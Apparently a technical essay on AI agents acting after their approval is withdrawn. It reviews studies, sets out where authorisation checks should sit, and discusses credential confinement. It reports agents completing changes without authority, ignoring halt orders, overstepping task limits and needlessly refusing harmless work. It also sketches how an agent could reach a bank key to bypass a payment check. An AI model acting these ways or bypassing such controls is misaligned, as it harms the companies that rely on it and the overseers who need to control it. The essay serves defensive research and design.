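An agent doesn't notice changes automatically, because it works from a transcript of what its tools returned earlier. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) gives an example built with OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. The agent reads a shop's settings, which give free shipping to orders of 100 or more. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50 outside the agent's view. The agent later decides that an order of 60 doesn't qualify, because its transcript still contains the old threshold.

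### Eighteen tasks with a change partway through

Santos-Grueiro ran four studies of how agents behave when their authority changes. All four used the same five models: Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model; Gemma 4 31B, a larger open model; GPT-5.6 Sol; and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In the service study, agents built with LangGraph carried out 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a local service. The agents' instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions it depended on still held. An agent would read the records, prepare the change and then write it. When the first preparation or write returned, the test program withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on, such as a record's version.

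In the silent condition, the agent received no signal. In the notice condition, the result of the preparation included a factual statement of what had changed. In the status condition, the agent had a tool for querying the current status but had to decide to use it. Each task had two different changes, so each model had 36 runs per condition on services that didn't check authority themselves. A separate program then read the services' logs and counted the tasks that the agent had completed without authority:

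| Model | Silent | Silent, change visible by rereading | Notice | Status tool | Queried status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 11 of 14 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 13 of 14 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT | 25 of 36 | 8 of 14 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

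Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer some of the requests.

The silent totals overstate how careless the models were. In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the test program changed the approval or the agent's right to continue its run, and the agent had no tool that could detect this. Any agent that finished the task in one of those runs did so without authority. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools for reading and waiting. Those runs are a fairer test of attention, and GPT and Sonnet still completed more than half of the tasks in them without authority.

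Notices helped every model. In 12 of its 15 remaining failures, Qwen sent the write together with the preparation, before a notice could arrive.

Two runs of the same task can also differ before anything changes, so a comparison of totals might credit the notice with a difference that was already there. Santos-Grueiro therefore decided in advance to pair a silent run with a notice run only if both had the same task and the same change, the model's responses were identical up to the change, and the notice arrived before any write reached the service. In GPT's 20 pairs, unauthorised completions fell from 17 in the silent runs to none in the notice runs. They fell from 29 to none in Sonnet's 34 pairs, from 15 to none in Fable's 19, from 32 to eight in Gemma's 32, and from 14 to three in Qwen's 22. Each of these drops would be very unlikely by chance. This is good evidence that the three strongest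 models follow the rule once they know about a change.

When agents had a status tool, much depended on whether they checked it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Both models completed all 72 runs in which nothing changed, so Sonnet was just as able to do the tasks. Sonnet also never completed a task without authority after it received a notice.

Santos-Grueiro repeated the runs on services that did check authority. In 42 of those 108 runs, the agent still had a permitted way to finish, for example by renewing an outdated premise. GPT found that way in 30 of the 42, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable found it in all 29 that its provider answered.

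### Publishing code after a revocation

The OpenHands study gave agents two longer tasks. In each, the agent fixed a historical bug in Requests, a Python library, then tested the code, recorded a commit and asked a release service to publish it to production. The instructions named a status command and told the agent to publish to *staging*, a separate target with its own approval, if it lost the approval for production. Each model did both tasks twice under each of four conditions.

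In one condition, the test program withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it, and the release service checked only that the code in production was still the expected version. GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 of their runs. Their code passed its tests, so nothing about the work itself looked wrong.

In another condition, the test program withdrew the approval in the same way, but the service also checked the approval. None of these three models queried the approval's status before first trying to publish, and the service refused all 12 attempts. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. Staging had its own valid approval, so they weren't evading the refusal. But the instructions named staging as the fallback, so the result doesn't show that agents would find an authorised alternative on their own. When the agents could see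 the revocation, all 12 runs ended in staging.

Qwen and Gemma published in only two of their 32 runs, and 22 of the other 30 reached the execution limit. Their failure to publish revoked code is therefore weak evidence that they noticed the revocation.

### Scoring authorisation beside task success

A developer could miss all of this by measuring only whether agents finish their tasks. For the retail study, Santos-Grueiro used three tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark in which agents serve simulated shop customers. He kept the original tools and the official scorer. He added a permission to act on the customer's account, which the owner could revoke, and a tool for checking that permission.

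In three runs per model, the owner revoked this permission just before the agent's first change. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change every time, and the official scorer gave all 12 runs full credit. Qwen rarely finished these tasks even under normal conditions, but it made one unauthorised change, which also received full credit. The scorer compares only the shop's database with the expected result, and the permission was stored elsewhere.

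In other runs, the agent learned of the revocation when it queried the status. Qwen never queried it. The other four models withheld the change in every run and got no credit. A developer who chose agents by this score would prefer one that ignored revocations.

Counting only unauthorised changes would be misleading too, because an agent that refuses everything would score perfectly. The study of flagged records measured both unauthorised changes and needless refusals. It used 54 synthetic tasks, each run once without a problem and four times with a change such as an expired approval or a cancelled run. Before its final decision, the model received the result of the test environment's check on whether the required facts still held. It then had to commit or abort, and could not check again.

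| Model | Committed despite a flag | Aborted although nothing was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 207 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Gemma | 0 of 215 | 29 of 54 |
| GPT | 4 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Fable | 8 of 128 | 7 of 33 |
| Sonnet | 0 of 215 | 32 of 54 |

Judged only by the end result, Qwen succeeded in 262 of 270 runs, but it had authority in only 55. GPT avoided nearly all the flagged changes but did none of the harmless work. It said it needed to check again, which the study didn't allow. The 54 refusals probably exaggerate how much ordinary work GPT would block, because asking to check again would be reasonable in practice and GPT finished every unchanged run in the service study. The commit option's name, "safe_commit", may also have influenced the models.

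One way to combine the two measures is to count the runs in which the agent both finished the task and stayed within its authority. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did this for 13 models on 648 tasks in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. Each task had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut. For instance, an agent given a contact record to write a follow-up email might also search a manager's mailbox.

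| Model | Finished the task | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 39.9% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 25.1% |

Of these three models, Sonnet 4.6 finished the most tasks, but Ministral finished the most without overstepping. Across the 13 models, those that finished more tasks generally overstepped more often. The weakest models stayed within bounds partly because they did so little, and Llama-4-Maverick overstepped in only 2.9% of runs.

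At least one run succeeded without overstepping in 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed, so most tasks didn't force the agent to break a rule. However, people who inspected 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route workable in only 70% of them. The benchmark tests whether agents respect limits that stay the same, so it doesn't show whether they would notice a withdrawn approval.

### How far the four studies reach

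The service study ran each of its 18 synthetic tasks once per condition, and the OpenHands study had only two tasks. Repeated runs of one task aren't independent samples, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of failure rates for real companies. The results also depend on approval rules that Santos-Grueiro wrote, including those he added to τ-bench and OpenHands.

Fable's figures are the least certain. Anthropic's interface refused 107 of Fable's 288 service runs and 109 of its 270 runs with flagged records, under a category for cyber risks that also catches harmless security work. It refused every run of three service tasks and none of six others, so Fable's answered runs cover a different mix of tasks from the other models' runs. Refusals were about as common in runs without a change as in runs with one, which suggests the changes didn't trigger them.

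### Reminders, current values and orders to stop

Later work supports the distinction between telling an agent about a change and expecting it to check for one. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by changing a value after an agent had read it but before the agent acted on it. In one workflow, the location of a clinic appointment changed before the agent booked it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 runs when the confirmation page gave no extra information, in two when the page included a reminder to check and a link to the source, and in 15 when the page showed the current location. The agent followed the link in only one of the 16 runs with the reminder.

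In the other workflow, the agent approved insurance claims after a policy limit had changed. Opus 5 reread the policy without help in all ten runs and approved the right amount each time. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in one of ten runs without help and in nine of ten when the page showed the current policy. The instructions for this task referred to the policy in force at approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording. That may be why Opus 5 reread the source in this task but not in the clinic task, although the tasks also differed in other ways. Both workflows ran in a simulated workplace with one run per condition, and Sonnet 5's improvement was no longer statistically significant after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all their tests.

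For invoice 4711, the runtime could therefore put the current account number and approval status into the agent's transcript just before the payment call. That would probably help more than instructing the agent to be careful. Lilienthal and Hong's attempt to reduce risky plans by rewording the user's instruction also achieved very little.

An agent can notice a signal and still not obey it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026), agents checking the health of a server received an order to halt partway through. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now old models, did not stop in any of their 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it was in the output of a command, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs on the same task. A program outside the model that ended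 the run when the order appeared worked in all 120 trials. The remaining commands only read information, so an agent might take an order to halt more seriously before a payment.

Newer models do much better with explicit refusals. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026), agents carried out none of 300 denied actions and completed 293 of 300 approved ones. In a larger set, agents left 68 of 3,300 approved actions unfinished, 44 of them by GPT-6.1-Sol. In one case, that model cancelled one item as approved, then asked again about a second that also had approval. A clear denial is closer to a notice than to a silent change, so these results don't show that the same models would check whether an approval had been withdrawn.

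Training can improve how models respond to changes they can see. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three small open models a list of planned actions, the facts each action depended on, and events such as a revoked permission. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions that an event had just blocked. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), one model withdrew 63% to 86% of such actions, depending on the set of test cases. But an earlier version wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had a second valid source of support, a case its training examples never included. The tests simulated all actions and included none of the strongest current models.

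Greater capability alone doesn't reliably make an agent keep to stated limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested agents under pressure to reach a goal and found that models of similar ability differed widely in how well they kept to those limits. It recommends stating the limits clearly, but not as a replacement for technical containment.

### After the agent's last look

Better models could prevent most of the failures described so far. They could query the status before every write, wait for the result of a preparation, and stop refusing harmless work. They can't respond to a withdrawal that comes after their last look. Suppose the agent last reads the approval at time o, the manager withdraws it at time r, and the payment commits at time c, with

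o < r < c.

Suppose that on another Thursday the manager doesn't withdraw the approval. The agent has read the same things on both days, so it has no basis for acting differently. It will either make an unauthorised payment on the first day or block a legitimate one on the second. A more capable model would have the same problem, and another separate read only moves o closer to c.

The late revocations in the retail study were of this kind. They came immediately before the change, so those runs show a fault in the scorer but can't be used to judge how attentive the models were. In the OpenHands study, by contrast, the agents could have run the status command before trying to publish.

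For ordinary withdrawals, the remaining gap may be small. Suppose the manager withdraws one approval in 200, at a random moment in the three days between Monday's approval and Thursday's payment. An agent that never rereads the approval would make one unauthorised payment in 200, while an agent that always rereads it ten seconds before paying, and obeys what it reads, would make about one in 5.2 million.

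How often the agent checks therefore matters much more here than the last ten seconds. If it checked as often as GPT did in the service study (34 of 36 runs), about one payment in 3,600 would go out after approval was withdrawn. At Sonnet's rate (12 of 36), about one in 300 would. Both estimates use checking rates from synthetic tasks, and better instructions or training might raise those rates.

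The estimate also assumes that the payment's timing doesn't affect when the manager withdraws approval, and that nobody delays the payment. A manager may notice a problem only when a message announces that the payment is about to go out, which makes a withdrawal in the last few seconds more likely. An attacker who can hold up the request after the agent's last read can lengthen the gap from ten seconds to an hour. If the manager withdrew the approval during that hour, even an agent that rereads the approval before every payment would still pay.

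## Where the check must sit and who holds the credential

The last check on invoice 4711 has to happen outside the model, because the manager can withdraw the approval after the model has read it. The check can run in the agent's own program, in a gateway between that program and the bank, or in the service that makes the payment. Designers disagree about which place is best. A check in the agent's program is the easiest to add, a gateway lets one policy cover many tools, and only the service can check the approval and make the payment in a single step.

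### Three places for the check

Most agent frameworks provide *middleware*, code that runs between the model's request and the tool. A developer can add a check there without the bank's involvement. Microsoft (2026) argues for governing agents at this point, and its Agent Framework lets developers intercept and change an agent's behaviour at every stage. Middleware can also use information the bank never receives, such as the user's original request and the results of other tools. It can block a request containing confidential text before the text leaves the company, whereas an outside service can refuse the request only after receiving it. Santos-Grueiro therefore excludes such disclosures from the guarantees of his check at the service.

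The weakness of middleware is that it runs in the same program as the agent it controls. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a summary of Microsoft's open-source software for enforcing policies on agents, the toolkit enforces them in Python middleware, not in the operating system. Its documentation recommends running agents in separate containers, isolated environments on the same machine.

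A gateway runs outside the agent's program and can serve many agents. Without one, a company with 20 tools might have to write the rule "no payment without a live approval" in several places and keep the copies consistent. Santos-Grueiro's experience suggests that sharing the logic is practical. The 227-line program that evaluates approvals was identical in six test systems, and the adapters for three of them were 90 to 101 lines long. Sharing a policy doesn't require a gateway, though. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points where an agent's program can consult a common policy, but the program itself applies the resulting decision.

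A gateway that keeps its own copy of permissions can also be out of date, as Liu and colleagues showed by blocking the delivery of permission withdrawals. Even a gateway that checks with the approval service every time leaves a gap between that check and the bank's action.

A check in the service can close that gap with a transaction or a reservation. But adding the check requires changing the service, and a company can rarely change its bank's software.

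The check can be split because only some of its results can go out of date. A request that matches the approved digest will still match later unless someone alters it, but the approval may no longer be in force. In one of Santos-Grueiro's systems, CommitGate first checks the signatures and compares the request with the approval. The code repository then checks only that the approval record and the current version of the code are unchanged, in the same transaction that publishes the new version. This keeps most of the logic out of the repository, but it is safe only if every request goes through CommitGate first.

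### Every route to the payment

The requirement that nothing may bypass the check is called *complete mediation*. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, state it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They apply it to the whole life of a system, including startup, recovery and maintenance. They are also wary of caching the results of earlier checks to save time, because the system must update those results whenever someone's authority changes. A gateway that relies on an old copy of the permissions can allow an action that is no longer authorized.

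Less common routes are easy to miss. Santos-Grueiro cites a 2024 advisory for Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software, about a flaw that let users rebuild an earlier run even after the approval for its script was revoked. For invoice 4711, the equivalent might be a "retry failed payments" button that an administrator uses after an outage.

A check can also exist in one interface and be missing from another. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a decision record from a content management system's documentation, describes an approval digest that protected reviewers in one interface. A second interface, the Tool Playground, returned no digest, so nothing tied an approval given there to what the reviewer had read. When the same code failed to record who had approved an action, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway.

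A model that chooses its own tools can unintentionally use one that the approval settings omit. In Santos-Grueiro's LangChain tests, five models attempted 131 changes to tickets, and at least one attempt used such a tool. LangChain's own approval step would not have required approval for it, but the added checks covered it. They allowed the 62 changes that had a current approval for that exact change and refused the other 69.

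### The confused deputy

A request can go through the right program and still misuse that program's powers. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* gives the classic example. A company let customers use a compiler that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

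The compiler was acting for both the company and the customer, and it used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. Nobody had broken into anything. The Unix programs in the file race likewise used the administrator's powers on behalf of an ordinary user.

A payment component is a deputy too. It has the company's permission to move money, and it acts on requests from an agent that reads suppliers' emails. If it checks only whether it has permission to pay supplier S-118, the check always passes. Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries the permission to use it. With a capability, the customer would have had to supply both the output file's name and permission to write to it. Similarly, a request to pay the invoice must carry an approval for that payment, and the component must rely on that approval instead of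 its own general permission.

### Who can use the bank key

These protections fail if the agent can pay without going through them. Suppose the bank accepts any request that contains the company's secret key, and the key is stored where the agent's terminal commands can read it. On Wednesday the manager withdraws the approval. On Thursday the payment component refuses to pay, so the agent, still trying to finish its task, finds the key and sends the request to the bank itself. The approval record was correctly signed and withdrawn, but the bank pays because it checks only the key and never consults the record.

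Bindschaedler and colleagues call the remedy *credential confinement*, which means that only the component that checks approvals may hold the credential for the final action. They point out that this separation used to be unnecessary, because the programmer who approved a code change on GitHub and then merged it also held the login used for the merge. With an agent, a person reviews the change, but the agent's process, running elsewhere, may hold the login.

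The table compares the two arrangements for invoice 4711, assuming that the manager approved a payment to the correct account:

| On Thursday | The agent's process can reach the key | Only the payment component can reach the key |
|---|---|---|
| The manager has withdrawn the approval, and the agent calls the bank directly | The bank pays | The bank rejects the call |
| An email persuades the agent to use a different account | The agent can pay that account | The component refuses, because the approval names another account |
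| An attacker controls the agent's process | The attacker can make any payment the key allows | The attacker can block payments but can't forge an approval |
| An attacker controls the payment component | The attacker can make any payment the key allows | The attacker can make any payment the key allows |

The last row shows the drawback of confinement, which is that the company has to trust one component completely. That component should therefore be small and do little else.

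Moving the key to another file isn't enough if the agent runs under the same user account and can read that file. The agent must also be unable to change the component's code, obtain a new key with the user's login, or write to the approval service. If the agent can edit the supplier's record before the manager approves the payment, it can redirect the money without access to the key.

Many coding agents don't meet these conditions. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Claude Code and Cursor restrict access to files and the network, but typically run terminal commands that can access the user's credentials. The design Bindschaedler and colleagues propose assumes the agent is confined but doesn't confine it. Santos-Grueiro's OpenHands tests did confine the agent, because the release service kept the repository and the approvals outside its sandbox.

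A check in the agent's own program may be enough to catch mistakes in most runs, since an honest agent won't go looking for keys. A company that worries only about wrong invoice numbers might accept that. But Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that mechanisms for preventing mistakes have little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass them, and an agent that reads outside text can receive instructions to bypass the check.

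### What frameworks do when an approved call runs

Santos-Grueiro compared several agent frameworks and products, using mostly source code and documentation he consulted on 11 October 2026. The table also includes decision record 0030, which Microsoft's governance toolkit project accepted on 13 September 2026.

| Framework or document | What the approval covers | What the software reads again when the call runs |
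|---|---|---|
| LangChain 1.4.4 | The pending call at the same position in the list | Neither the approval policy nor outside records |
| OpenHands SDK 1.47.0 | Every action waiting at that moment | Neither the approval policy nor outside records |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | A call identifier and a fingerprint of the arguments | The stored decision for that call |
| Claude Code | Not covered in the comparison | Where a file's path leads, when it opens the file |
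| Codex | The documentation doesn't say what a one-time approval covers | Not covered in the comparison |
| Decision record 0030 | One exact action | The approval, in the same step that uses it up |

LangChain's matching by position is safe only while the list of calls stays the same. With OpenHands, a manager who confirms the invoice payment also releases anything else that is waiting. The fingerprint in OpenAI's SDK would catch a change from invoice 4711 to 4712, but not an edited bank account if the account isn't among the arguments. Claude Code's recheck deals with a file path that somebody redirects after the approval, which is one form of the old race between checking a file and using it.

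Only decision record 0030 clearly says that an approval works once. The comparison doesn't report whether the other five allow a second use, but it notes that LangGraph 1.2.10, which LangChain's agents run on, keeps an approval with no expiry and no way to withdraw it. A developer could test for reuse by stopping the program just after an approved call and restarting it from the saved state.

Decision record 0030 is the closest of the six to Santos-Grueiro's proposed rule, but it is a design decision, so a company would still have to check which release of the toolkit implements it. The company would also have to check whether the "same step" includes the bank's payment or only the toolkit's own record of the approval. If it includes only the record, a withdrawal of the approval can't interfere with its use, but the facts at the bank can still change before the payment.

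The comparison also leaves out the details of some authorisation problems, which Santos-Grueiro found while preparing it and reported privately to the developers. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the permission prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Workspace take effect before a tool call runs but don't produce an approval record that a later component could check. A company that puts a payment component behind one of these products has to build that record itself.

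### What a claimed boundary has to show

A vendor that says its product "enforces approvals" might mean any of these arrangements. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for testing such claims. Its profile, EBL-Core, separates the decision that an action may run from the permission to run it.

In their example, a company wants to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient called Alice. The agent proposes one exact transfer of 7,500. The system checks it against a basic policy that limits transfers to 10,000 and an everyday policy that limits them to 9,000. The everyday policy can add requirements but can't remove any of the basic policy's. If the transfer passes, the system records the decision, the evidence and the policy versions. That record can't move money, but a separate component uses it to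 issue an *execution grant*, a single-use permission for that transfer.

To use the grant, the payment component must confirm that it is unused and unexpired, that the transfer is the same, and that the policies, evidence and relevant circumstances haven't changed. It then makes one indivisible change:

```
(grant: issued,  accounts: before the transfer)
        →
(grant: used,    accounts: after the transfer)
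```

As in the earlier transaction for invoice 4711, a revocation counts only if it comes before this change.

The profile has four levels:

| Level | What the system must provide | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A decision with a stable reason, and refusal of malformed requests | That the decision concerns one exact action |
| 1 | A verifiable decision about one complete action, with the policy versions | That the permission to act depends on the decision |
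| 2 | A single-use grant, with the check and the effect in one step | That no other route leads to the same effect |
| 3 | An independent verifier, published tests and comparisons across implementations or environments | That no other route leads to the same effect |

Level 2 is the minimum for claiming conformance, and a permission prompt alone reaches Level 0 at most, however carefully the user reads it.

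Wu and colleagues tested a small Python version. All 34 fixed cases and 15 further checks gave the expected result. In each of 100 trials, they sent 32 simultaneous requests to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. Another 100 races between a revocation and a transfer all ended correctly. These tests show that programmers can implement the rules, but they provide little evidence about security in use, since the program kept its grants in memory and only simulated transfers. The researchers work for a security company, and nobody has yet reported an independent implementation.

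The profile can also block ordinary work if the recorded circumstances are too broad. In the example, they include the version of the company's ledger, so any other payment that changes that version makes the grant useless.

Even Level 3 doesn't cover credential confinement. Wu and colleagues list exclusive control of the credential and the absence of other routes as assumptions about each installation. A product could therefore pass every test in the profile even if the agent's terminal held a copy of the bank key.

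A company would have to supply the missing evidence for its own installation. It could list every credential that can move money and every process that can read each one, then have testers try to pay from inside the agent's environment without going through the payment component, including during restarts and retries. Afterwards it could compare the bank statement with the used grants, because each payment the agent makes should match exactly one. A payment with no matching grant would reveal a route the testers missed, but only after the money had gone.

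### The bank that nobody can change

The hardest case is a service that can't be modified, which is also the most common case for payments. If only a gateway holds the bank key, the agent can't pay directly, and the company can withhold the payment until the gateway sends the request. The gateway can keep the approvals in its own database and mark approval 3 as used just before it sends the request. This works like the earlier single-database transaction, and the bank doesn't need to know about the approval.

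Facts that the bank holds can still change after the gateway's check, and the gateway still needs an idempotency key to retry safely after a crash.

If the approvals stay in a separate service, a small gap remains between reading an approval and sending the request, but this matters less than who can reach the key. The earlier estimate assumed that the manager withdraws one approval in 200, at a random moment over three days. A gateway that reads the approval a tenth of a second before sending the request would then make about one unauthorised payment in 520 million. If the agent could reach the key and bypassed the gateway in one of every 10,000 payments after a withdrawal, it would make about one in two million, roughly 260 times as many. Both results rest on invented figures, and an attacker who can delay the request would raise the first. Even so, a company with an ordinary bank should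 probably confine the key before trying to close the gap.

Existing tests don't settle how well this works. Santos-Grueiro ran the same cases with the check in different places, but he controlled every service in those tests and could change them all.

A better comparison would run the same payment tasks with the check in the agent's program, in a gateway and, where possible, in the service. It would include a database that supports transactions, a payment service that offers only idempotency keys, and a website built for people. In each arrangement, the agent's process would have access to the credential in half the runs. The researchers would change the request, withdraw approvals before and after the last check, plant instructions to bypass the check, and cut the connection to the approval service. They would count unauthorised payments and wrongly refused ones, and record how much code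 each new tool needed.

If a gateway with a confined key matched a check in the service except on facts the service holds, most companies could use a gateway and reserve atomic checks for those facts. If agents never used a credential within their reach, even when an email told them to, there would be a stronger case for the simpler check in the agent's program. The test would have to be large because rare failures matter. If 300 independent runs produced no unauthorised payments, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. For a company with 2,000 invoices a month, that would be about 20 unauthorised payments a month.
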